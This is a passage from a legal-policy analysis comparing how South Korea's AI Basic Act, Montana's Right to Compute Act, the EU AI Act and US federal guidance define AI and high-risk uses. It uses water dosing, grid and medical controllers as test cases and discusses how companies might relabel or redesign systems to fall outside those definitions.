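The act's heavier duties apply to high-impact AI. As CSET translates it, this means an AI system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that someone uses in a listed area. The areas include:

- energy supply;
- the production of drinking water;
- health care services and medical devices;
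- nuclear materials and facilities;
- transport.

The list also includes hiring, loans, student assessment and some decisions by public bodies. It omits sewage and flood defence, so it would not cover a Korean city's storm pumps if they were controlled by machine learning, but the government can add areas by decree.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the act, explained in a 2025 draft guideline how to judge whether an effect is significant. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a company should consider which rights and interests are at stake, how far the system raises the risk to them, and the system's benefits and social acceptability. Considering benefits could mislead in the case of the coagulant. A neural network that doses better than the formula on 360 days a year has real benefits, but they do not make a dose of 5 on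 the remaining days any safer.

The ministry's draft decree of November 2025 had similar criteria, namely the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential to infringe fundamental rights. A company can ask the ministry whether its system is high-impact, and under the draft the ministry would answer within 30 days, Asia Business Daily reported.

The final guideline, which the ministry issued on the day the act took effect, is much narrower. Park reports that for electricity and drinking water it covers only fully automated supply. The neural network could be high-impact if it sends its dose straight to the pump, but probably isn't if it proposes a dose every ten minutes and someone at the plant clicks to accept it. That person would have to approve 144 proposals a day and might soon stop checking them. Neither the US memorandum M-25-21 nor the European Commission's draft guidelines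 exempt a system merely because a person is involved.

The Korean act is not limited to fully automated systems either. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* noted, when the ministry's guidelines were still drafts, that they are not binding and that courts would settle disputes. A supplier that relied on the click would therefore be taking a risk.

The guideline narrows the hospital categories in the same way, to health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene and to devices in the highest risk class. A sepsis alert that a doctor reviews would probably fall outside the first category. The decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear plants, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. These exemptions do not cover waterworks or power grids.

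The ministry has said that few systems apart from highly automated cars currently qualify and that the category is meant for future risks. A water treatment plant may soon qualify too. Sidae's *부산시 상수도 공정제어·수질관리 AI로 한다* reports that the city of Busan is planning an AI treatment plant at Myeongjang with automatic, real-time process control, the first at a local Korean waterworks. The city says it wants the plant to run itself, and consultants have already surveyed the chemical dosing equipment, filters and pumps. If the finished plant sets its own doses, it would fit even the ministry's narrow category.

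### Who owes the Korean duties

Under Article 34, a company that provides high-impact AI must have plans for managing its risks, explaining its results and protecting its users. It must also have people oversee the system and keep records of these measures. Other articles require the company to check in advance whether its system is high-impact and to tell users if it is. The company must "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but faces no penalty if it does not.

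For other breaches, the ministry can order a company to correct or suspend its service and impose a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. That fine is trivial for a large equipment supplier. An order to suspend the software that runs a treatment plant is a much stronger threat, though the ministry would have to be sure the plant could run without it.

The act has an unusual test for who counts as an operator. If a software company trains the dosing network and a reseller supplies it to a city's waterworks, the ministry considers both companies operators with duties. It considers the waterworks a user, and the households that drink the water neither. The plan to protect users therefore protects the waterworks from its supplier. The ministry also asks suppliers to try to compensate users after an incident, although a waterworks could usually claim under its contract. The ministry's guideline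 recommends considering affected people as well, but Park finds no basis for that in the act.

The ministry expects suppliers to monitor the system while it runs, provide a way to stop it, inspect it regularly and train the staff. Park objects that most developers have no practical way to intervene in a plant that someone else runs. The objection is weaker for a supplier with a maintenance contract and a remote connection, but only the waterworks has staff on site. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the organisation that runs the system.

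A waterworks that trained its own neural network might have no duties under the act. The act defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, and the ministry excludes organisations that use AI internally or sell products made with its help, which could include drinking water. Public ownership alone would not exempt a waterworks, because the act's definition of an operator includes municipal bodies. If Busan developed its own AI software and supplied it to other cities, it would become an operator.

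Park considers this reading wrong. The act's second kind of operator provides products or services "by use of" a developer's AI, a description that fits a waterworks better than a reseller. A court could agree, and the duties would then apply to the waterworks. The presidential council has also called for amendments to the act, saying its regulatory provisions are unclear and hard to enforce.

The ministry revised its guideline on high-impact AI on 29 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026). It is not known to have ruled on a particular water or electricity controller or to have issued a fine, though its reply to a supplier's question might never become public. The ministry has also suspended fines and most investigations for the act's first year, except in serious matters such as deaths or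 human rights abuses, so it could still act during that year if a water supply were poisoned.

### Montana's short duty

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) uses the OECD's word "infers" but replaces "machine-based" with "machine learning-based". The engineer's formula, whose status is uncertain under the OECD definition, is plainly outside Montana's. So are expert systems and hand-built optimisers, which the OECD includes. It is unclear whether the fitted formula is covered, because machine learning textbooks usually begin with straight-line regression, while many engineers would call the same calculation ordinary statistics.

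The act takes its list of infrastructure facilities from *Definitions* (2025), a section of a trespassing law in the Montana Code Annotated. The list includes water treatment and wastewater plants, pump stations, power stations, substations and regulated dams, as well as steelworks and prisons. It was written to keep intruders out, but it also works reasonably well as a list of places where a bad controller could do harm. It leaves out hospitals, though, where badly controlled ventilation can also harm people.

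The act's duty applies when a "critical" AI system controls such a facility in whole or in part. A system is critical if its makers designed it to make a "consequential decision", or to be a substantial factor in one, and someone deploys it for that purpose. The act does not define a consequential decision. Colorado's 2024 act used the same phrase for decisions about a person's access to things like housing or a job. Controllers of dams and pumps rarely make decisions about individuals, so if a Montana court borrowed that meaning, no coagulant controller would be critical and the section would apply to almost nothing. Courts tend to avoid readings that leave a section with almost no effect. A court could therefore reasonably hold that a dose affecting a whole town's water is consequential, but a water company cannot be certain that it would.

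The exemptions add to the doubt. One covers systems for narrow procedural tasks, and a company might argue that setting one dose is such a task. Another covers software that communicates in natural language and makes recommendations, if its terms of use forbid unlawful content. A chatbot that told staff how much coagulant to add would fit the second exemption even if they always followed its advice, and a ban on unlawful content would not improve that advice.

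If the duty applies, whoever uses the system, public or private, must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider NIST's framework for managing AI risk, or the standard the act calls "ISO/IEC 4200", or another recognised framework. The number is probably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

A plan that federal rules require also counts as compliance, and the act does not require the plan to concern AI. A waterworks serving more than 3,300 people could cite the risk assessment that federal law already requires. That assessment concentrates on attacks and natural hazards, and may not cover whether the neural network could select a dose of 5.

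The first version of Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was stronger. It would have required operators to be able to switch off any AI that controlled critical infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have needed a fallback for running the facility without the AI, and would have had to review and test that fallback every year. For the coagulant, the fallback could have been the engineer's formula.

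In committee, the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested an amendment that removed all of this. The amended version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) substituted the written policy and added the condition that the AI be critical. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that the enacted law does not include the shutdown requirement.

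The operator develops the policy after deploying the system, with no deadline. The act doesn't require anyone to test the policy or send it to a regulator, and it names no penalty or enforcement agency. There is no known enforcement action. A household that fell ill might cite a missing policy in a negligence claim, but the act doesn't mention such claims.

The rest of the act could make it harder to regulate controllers of any kind. Government restrictions on the private use of "computational resources", which include analogue systems and technology for control, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act therefore protects use of the engineer's formula, even though its duties don't apply to the formula. If a county ordered every private water company to fit a manual override to its dosing equipment, a company could try to challenge the order. The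 county would have a good defence, because safe drinking water is an obvious compelling interest. The first version of the bill would have made such an order easier to defend for AI controllers, because it listed returning infrastructure to human control as a compelling interest.

### What naming the sector settles

The table assumes that a private company supplies the software, a Montana or Korean waterworks uses it, and nobody approves the doses.

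| Test | Engineer's formula | Fitted formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: AI system | Uncertain | Probably passes | Passes |
| Korea: drinking water, fully automated | Passes if reached | Passes | Passes |
| Korea: significant effect | Probably passes if reached | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Montana: machine learning | Fails | Uncertain | Passes |
| Montana: water treatment facility | Not reached | Passes if reached | Passes |
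| Montana: consequential decision | Not reached | Uncertain | Uncertain |

When a law names sectors, a vague definition of AI causes less trouble outside them. The Korean act attaches no high-impact duties to office heating, so nobody has to decide whether an office thermostat implements human judgment. But in a treatment plant, all three versions of the controller do the same job, so the definition still decides which of them the law covers.

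A clear definition of AI does not make up for a vague test elsewhere in the law. Montana's definition is much clearer than South Korea's, but a company with a neural network still cannot tell whether it must have a policy, because that depends on two undefined words. In South Korea, the ministry's interpretation of "operator" can matter more than the definition of AI, because it determines whether the people running a plant have any duties.

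The duty that Montana dropped would have suited every version of the controller, because staff need a tested way to run the plant by hand whether a formula or a neural network sets the wrong dose. A legislature could require this of any automatic system that doses drinking water, without mentioning AI, but it would need to exempt small waterworks or give them a simpler rule so that they don't all have to run a yearly drill.

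## The same systems under each definition

The table compares ten fixed and learned control systems under each law. Fixed and learned controllers often do the same job, so comparing them separates the effect of the definition of AI from the effect of the other legal tests. The table assumes that a designated critical entity runs the water and grid systems in the EU, with no adequate backup, and that a federal agency runs all ten systems in the US agency column. The sector rules are American. Each uncertain cell lists the deciding test after the colon.

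| System | OECD text | EU definition | EU high-risk status | US federal agency rules | Sector rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chlorine doser | Uncertain: inference | No | Not reached | Not AI | Chlorine limits |
| Learned chlorine doser | Yes | Yes | Probably: safety component | High-impact | Chlorine limits |
| Fixed grid protection scheme | Uncertain: inference | No | Not reached | Not AI | NERC review and tests |
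| Learned grid protection scheme | Yes | Yes | Probably: safety component | High-impact | Probably the same: "predetermined" conditions |
| Learned dispatch solver | Yes | Probably: optimisation exclusion | Uncertain: safety component | Probably high-impact: principal basis | Grid operating limits |
| Learned demand forecaster | Yes | Yes | Probably not: safety component | Uncertain: principal basis | None on the forecast itself |
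| Fixed insulin controller | Uncertain: inference | No | Not reached | Not AI | FDA special controls |
| Learned insulin controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | High-impact | FDA special controls |
| NEWS2 alert in software | Uncertain: inference | No | Not reached | Not AI | FDA device rules |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | Yes | Yes | Yes | High-impact | FDA device rules |

The OECD column is uncertain for the four fixed systems because the OECD never settled whether a hand-written rule "infers". The EU and US texts settle this by excluding rules written only by people. None of the results in the table depend on autonomy. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* points out that most computer programs run automatically once written, and gives Microsoft Word as an example.

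The "no" for the NEWS2 alert is the least certain in the EU column. The European Commission's guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, but they also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. "No" is probably right because NEWS2 only adds up points, which is simpler than the chained reasoning of an expert system.

These ten systems are also easier to classify than many real ones, because each is clearly either hand-written or learned. Epic's first sepsis model, a regression, would be marked uncertain in the EU column. The Romanian reservoir controller, which combines a hand-written formula with partly learned gains, might be too.

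### Where a wider definition would add duties

If the EU brought human-written rules into its definition, all four fixed systems would probably become high-risk, because each does the same job as a learned system that is already, or probably, high-risk. The practical effect would vary widely. A notified body already examines the fixed insulin controller before sale, so the AI Act would mostly repeat existing checks. The fixed chlorine doser has no comparable check, and the Act would require its supplier to look for conditions, such as a storm, in which the fixed dose is too low.

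Outside the water and grid sectors, the European Commission's draft examples of high-risk AI also include a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres, because it has a direct safety function. A conventional alarm that sounds at 60 degrees has the same function, and its failure could cause the same damage, but its maker has no obligations under the AI Act.

In the United States, removing M-25-21's exclusion for human-written rules would add duties only for federal agencies. The Tennessee Valley Authority might have to test and document its fixed protection schemes as high-impact AI, and Veterans Affairs might have to do the same for a NEWS2 alert. A town's waterworks or a private hospital would have no new duties, however broad the definition, because neither is a federal agency.

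Widening the definition wouldn't change how the demand forecaster is regulated either, because it already counts as AI under every definition. The use test excludes it from the EU's high-risk duties, and would also exclude a learned controller for the Maeslant barrier and probably one for the fans in a hospital isolation room. In its guidelines on the definition, the Commission expects the "vast majority" of systems that qualify as AI to have no duties under the Act. The law firm William Fry finds that the Commission has also resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly.

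The medical systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, regardless of which hospital uses them. Under the draft guidelines, the water and grid systems are high-risk only if the operator is a critical entity. Changing the definition of AI would not affect that requirement.

### Which gaps are complete

Each of the four fixed systems is subject to a binding rule that applies regardless of technique, so the gaps in their coverage are specific to AI law. But these rules give uneven protection. FDA and the grid coordinators review a controller before use, whereas the chlorine limits apply only to the water.

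The demand forecaster comes closest to being entirely unregulated. No rule in the table requires anyone to test it, although the grid operator who relies on it must still keep the grid within its limits. Software that switches 20,000 home batteries at once could be entirely unregulated in a state that has set no requirements for them, because each battery is too small for the NERC standards to apply. The definition of AI doesn't cause either gap, since the forecaster already counts as AI and the batteries would need a rule that counts their combined effect.

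### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Laws treat hand-written rules differently partly because their drafters started from different ideas of what AI is. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compares AI researchers' ideas of AI with those in policy documents. It uses a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook to sort definitions by whether they measure a machine against people or an ideal of rationality, and whether they concern thinking or behaviour.

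In a first survey, 98 AI researchers judged whether six technologies were AI. The shares who agreed at least somewhat were:

- Siri, Apple's voice assistant: 93%
- automated licence plate readers: 80%
- software that compares police booking photos: 74%
- Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 60%
- an infrared camera: 11%
- binoculars: 0%

In a second survey of 86 researchers, about two-thirds preferred definitions based on ideal rationality. When Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups, however, 57% of the definitions they found compared machines with people. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

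This evidence is limited because the researchers were volunteers, only 18 of them wrote their own definition, and a Microsoft document is weak evidence of what a legislator thinks. The six technologies also didn't include an industrial controller. The vacuum cleaner is the closest, because it senses its surroundings and acts on them without anyone's approval, and it divided the researchers most.

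Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions based on human abilities direct attention to imagined future machines and away from software already in use. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a partial counterexample. It defines AI by human intellectual abilities, yet it covers a neural network that doses coagulant, because legislators also named drinking water as an area of use.

Krafft and colleagues recommend the OECD's 2019 definition because it covers existing systems, such as licence plate readers, and specifies that the goals are human. But read literally, it also covers a float switch. The survey included nothing so simple, so it can't show whether researchers would accept that result.

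*A.I. go by many names (2024)* describes much the same split, between "rationalistic" and "humanistic" definitions, and argues that both neglect what AI is for. It proposes a definition that includes social purpose, mainly for researchers who need clarity in their work. In a statute, this would move part of the use test into the definition. If a company's chlorine doser then fell outside the law, both the company and a legislator trying to close the gap would find it harder to tell whether the technique or the purpose was the reason.

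### Spreadsheets, clockwork and neural networks

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, has argued for a broad definition of AI since the EU began work on the AI Act. Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, ask for the "simplest, broadest definition possible". They see the Act as mainly product law, which they think should cover all software. They argue that if a system might make a life-changing decision with no person present, people should check it beforehand and be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards, whether the system runs on "Excel macros, large language models, or steam-punk clockwork".

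The two chlorine dosers support this argument because either can leave too little chlorine in the water after a storm. A household could not tell from the water which technique had failed, and a supplier could have found either fault by testing the controller on past storms.

Haataja and Bryson can ask for such a broad definition because they want modest duties and a short, definite list of high-risk uses. They criticise the European Parliament for adding burdens that have nothing to do with AI. For example, they see no sense in requiring a fundamental rights review only when an employer uses AI, because hiring changes people's lives with or without software. They also oppose letting providers decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, because it would give unwilling companies "considerable wiggle room".

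Even with a short list of regulated uses, a broad definition leaves many systems to sort through. Suppose a waterworks has 400 control loops, of which 20 could endanger health and 3 use learned models. A broad definition with a good use test requires full documentation for only the 20 dangerous loops, but someone has to examine all 400 to find them. A narrow definition requires someone to examine only the 3 loops with learned models, but would miss at least 17 of the 20 dangerous ones. A well-run waterworks should already know which loops are dangerous, which makes the sorting easier, but a small one may not have the staff to prove it.

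Bryson, who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, calls the final version "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025). That judgement covers the whole law and does little to settle the argument about breadth, since the EU adopted a narrower definition than Haataja and Bryson had requested.

### What is different about learned control

Industry-friendly critics said early drafts of the EU's AI Act covered too much. Mikołaj Barczentewicz warned in a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2022) that the definitions could turn the Act into "a law governing all software". Grady (2023), in *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*, argued that the broad definition penalised technologies that posed no new risks, and that the Act should cover only the AI approaches that create significant challenges. Despite the paper's title, this narrower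 scope would make the law depend more on technique than a broad definition does.

The exclusion for human-written rules in the final Act answers much of this criticism. The case for keeping the exclusion rests on three features of learned control:

- Opacity. A few test cases are enough to check the fixed grid protection scheme, but not the neural network.
- Dependence on data. A chlorine network that has never seen a severe storm may contain no programming error at all. To find the fault, an inspector has to look at the records that trained it.
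- Drift. Retraining can make earlier test results out of date.

Duties designed for these features make little sense for a formula. The supplier of the fixed chlorine doser would have to report that it had no training data, which helps nobody. Excess paperwork can also be a legal problem. Under the EU's principle of proportionality, EU measures may not go beyond what their objectives require, and Schuett derives from this a requirement that definitions should not be too broad.

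But none of the three features is unique to AI. The fault that froze FirstEnergy's alarm program was in about four million lines of code, and nobody could have found it by reading a table of settings. An approval of the fixed chlorine dose can become out of date without any retraining, because the river changes.

A legislator could therefore apply each duty only to systems with the feature that justifies it. Systems fitted to data would need evidence about that data, and systems that their owners retrain would need a plan for changes. The EU's 2026 amendments already do this for the data requirements in Article 10, which are lighter for systems that involve no training. Such rules would let a broad definition impose less useless paperwork than Grady feared.

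### Rules that do without the term

Schuett proposes instead that lawmakers stop using the term AI to define a law's scope. The proposal starts from six requirements for legal definitions. Some come from constitutional principles. EU law must let people know precisely what their obligations are, and American courts can strike down a statute if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Others are good practice, such as choosing a definition that will survive technical change.

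Schuett then scores the term AI against three other ways of defining scope: by technique (such as reinforcement learning), application (such as facial recognition) and capability (such as acting physically on the environment).

| Requirement | The term AI | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too broad | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not too narrow | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
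| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

Schuett recommends combining the approaches, because a rule with several conditions is more precise and covers fewer systems that need no regulation. The paper's example is a rule for facial recognition systems that use supervised learning and are used by police. For waterworks, the equivalent might be "systems that set the dose of a disinfectant in drinking water without human approval and that use a model fitted to data". Deleting the last condition would also bring in the fixed doser. Legislators would then openly decide whether the technique matters, rather than leaving a court to decide by interpreting the word "infers".

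Schuett admits that the scores are subjective, and the precision score for applications looks too high. In the comparison of ten systems, the EU's definition of AI leaves one system in doubt, while its high-risk test leaves four, all because of the term "safety component". A law that defined its scope by application would need a similar term to separate a dosing pump from software that sorts customers' complaints, so dropping the word AI would shift much of the uncertainty to that term.

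Other scholars reply that courts routinely deal with imprecise terms and could develop a workable definition of AI case by case. Schuett answers that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that courts would face the same problem legislators had avoided. Views on this may also depend on legal tradition, since lawyers in common law countries are more used to judge-made definitions.

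Schuett called the term AI an "empty shell" in the EU's 2021 proposal because the annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined what was regulated. That point is dated because the EU later deleted the list of techniques. The definition in Article 3(1) now determines which systems count as AI, so the EU treats the fixed and learned chlorine dosers differently.

A rule can also regulate a function, whatever technique performs it. Schuett quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who argue that the law needs rules on unsafe driving and does not need to decide whether a partly autonomous car is a robot. The North American standard for grid protection schemes comes close to this approach. It works well where planners check how much damage a scheme could do, but poorly where reviewers have to read the scheme's logic. A function-based rule therefore needs extra evidence for systems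 whose logic nobody can read, so the technique still affects what evidence is required.

### Relabelling and redesign

Critics of every kind of definition warn that companies will evade it. Haataja and Bryson predict that undue burdens will lead people to pretend that their systems are not "intelligent". *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, published by the Dutch IT company Conclusion, suggests that providers may claim their models are too simple to be AI. Both are conjectures about incentives, and neither source describes a company that has done this.

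Selling a neural network as "smart automation" should make little difference under the EU definition, which depends on a system's architecture and functionality. Labels have more effect on the use test, because under the EU's 2026 amendments a safety function is a purpose that the provider determines. The failure limb limits that effect, since it would still cover a chlorine doser that its supplier marketed as a way to save chemicals.

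*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the American guidance excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor, from the term "AI system". A supplier might argue that this exclusion also covers an off-the-shelf pump with a learned controller. An agency should not accept that argument for equipment at a dam, because the pump is not comparable to a word processor and the duties in M-25-21 depend on what the AI does.

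The Commission's guidelines give better support to the claim that a model is too simple to count as AI. They exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Suppose a utility's neural network forecasts demand with an average error of 6%, and last week's average demand predicts it equally well. The provider could argue that the network's poor performance takes it outside the definition, even though it is as opaque as a good model. A court would probably start from the Act's own wording, which has no such exception.

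Redesigning a system gives a company a stronger argument than relabelling it. Suppose the water company uses its chlorine-dosing network to calculate doses for clear, cloudy and very cloudy water, and gets 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 milligrams per litre. An engineer copies these numbers into a table, which then replaces the network. The company can now argue that its doser follows a rule a person wrote. The better reading is that the system is still AI, because the numbers came from a model fitted to data during development, so the rules were not defined "solely" by people. But an inspector who saw only the finished table could not tell where the numbers came from.

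This redesign also makes the doser easier to inspect. Anyone can read the table and see that the doser never adds more than 1.6, although the numbers still depend on records that may not include a severe storm. Adding an optimiser after a dispatch network also has a practical benefit, because it prevents overloads whatever its legal effect. Having a worker click to approve 144 coagulant doses a day could take a Korean waterworks outside the high-impact category, but it may change little else.

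Avoiding the legal definition of AI would benefit companies most where sector law is weakest. A company that replaced a learned insulin controller with a formula would still need FDA clearance in the United States and a notified body's approval in the EU, so it would avoid only the AI-specific duties. A supplier of chlorine dosers that did the same would escape the only rules that require anyone to examine the controller's design and test results before use.

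The closest thing to a documented case of avoidance involves US agencies and the use test. FedScoop reported that some agencies removed the high-impact label from systems around the April 2026 deadline to comply or stop using them. The timing suggests the agencies may have been avoiding the requirements, but an agency might also have finished its assessment then and found that the label was wrong.

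A system can also go unregulated by accident if the people responsible for it don't think of it as AI. Krafft and colleagues cite earlier research in which city employees did not consider licence plate readers or booking photo software to be AI or machine learning, although most of the AI researchers surveyed did. An engineer who thinks of a learned voltage controller as ordinary automation could make the same mistake.

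No public case appears to show a company relabelling or redesigning an infrastructure controller to escape an AI law. This absence means little so far, because companies have had few duties to avoid. The EU's high-risk duties for water and electricity do not start until December 2027, and South Korea has suspended most fines for its act's first year.

Better evidence may come from companies' files. Freshfields, a law firm, advises businesses that claim their systems fall outside the EU definition to keep detailed technical documentation explaining why. This is ordinary legal caution, not a sign of evasion. If an authority could obtain the file on the chlorine table, it could check whether the company had mentioned the network.
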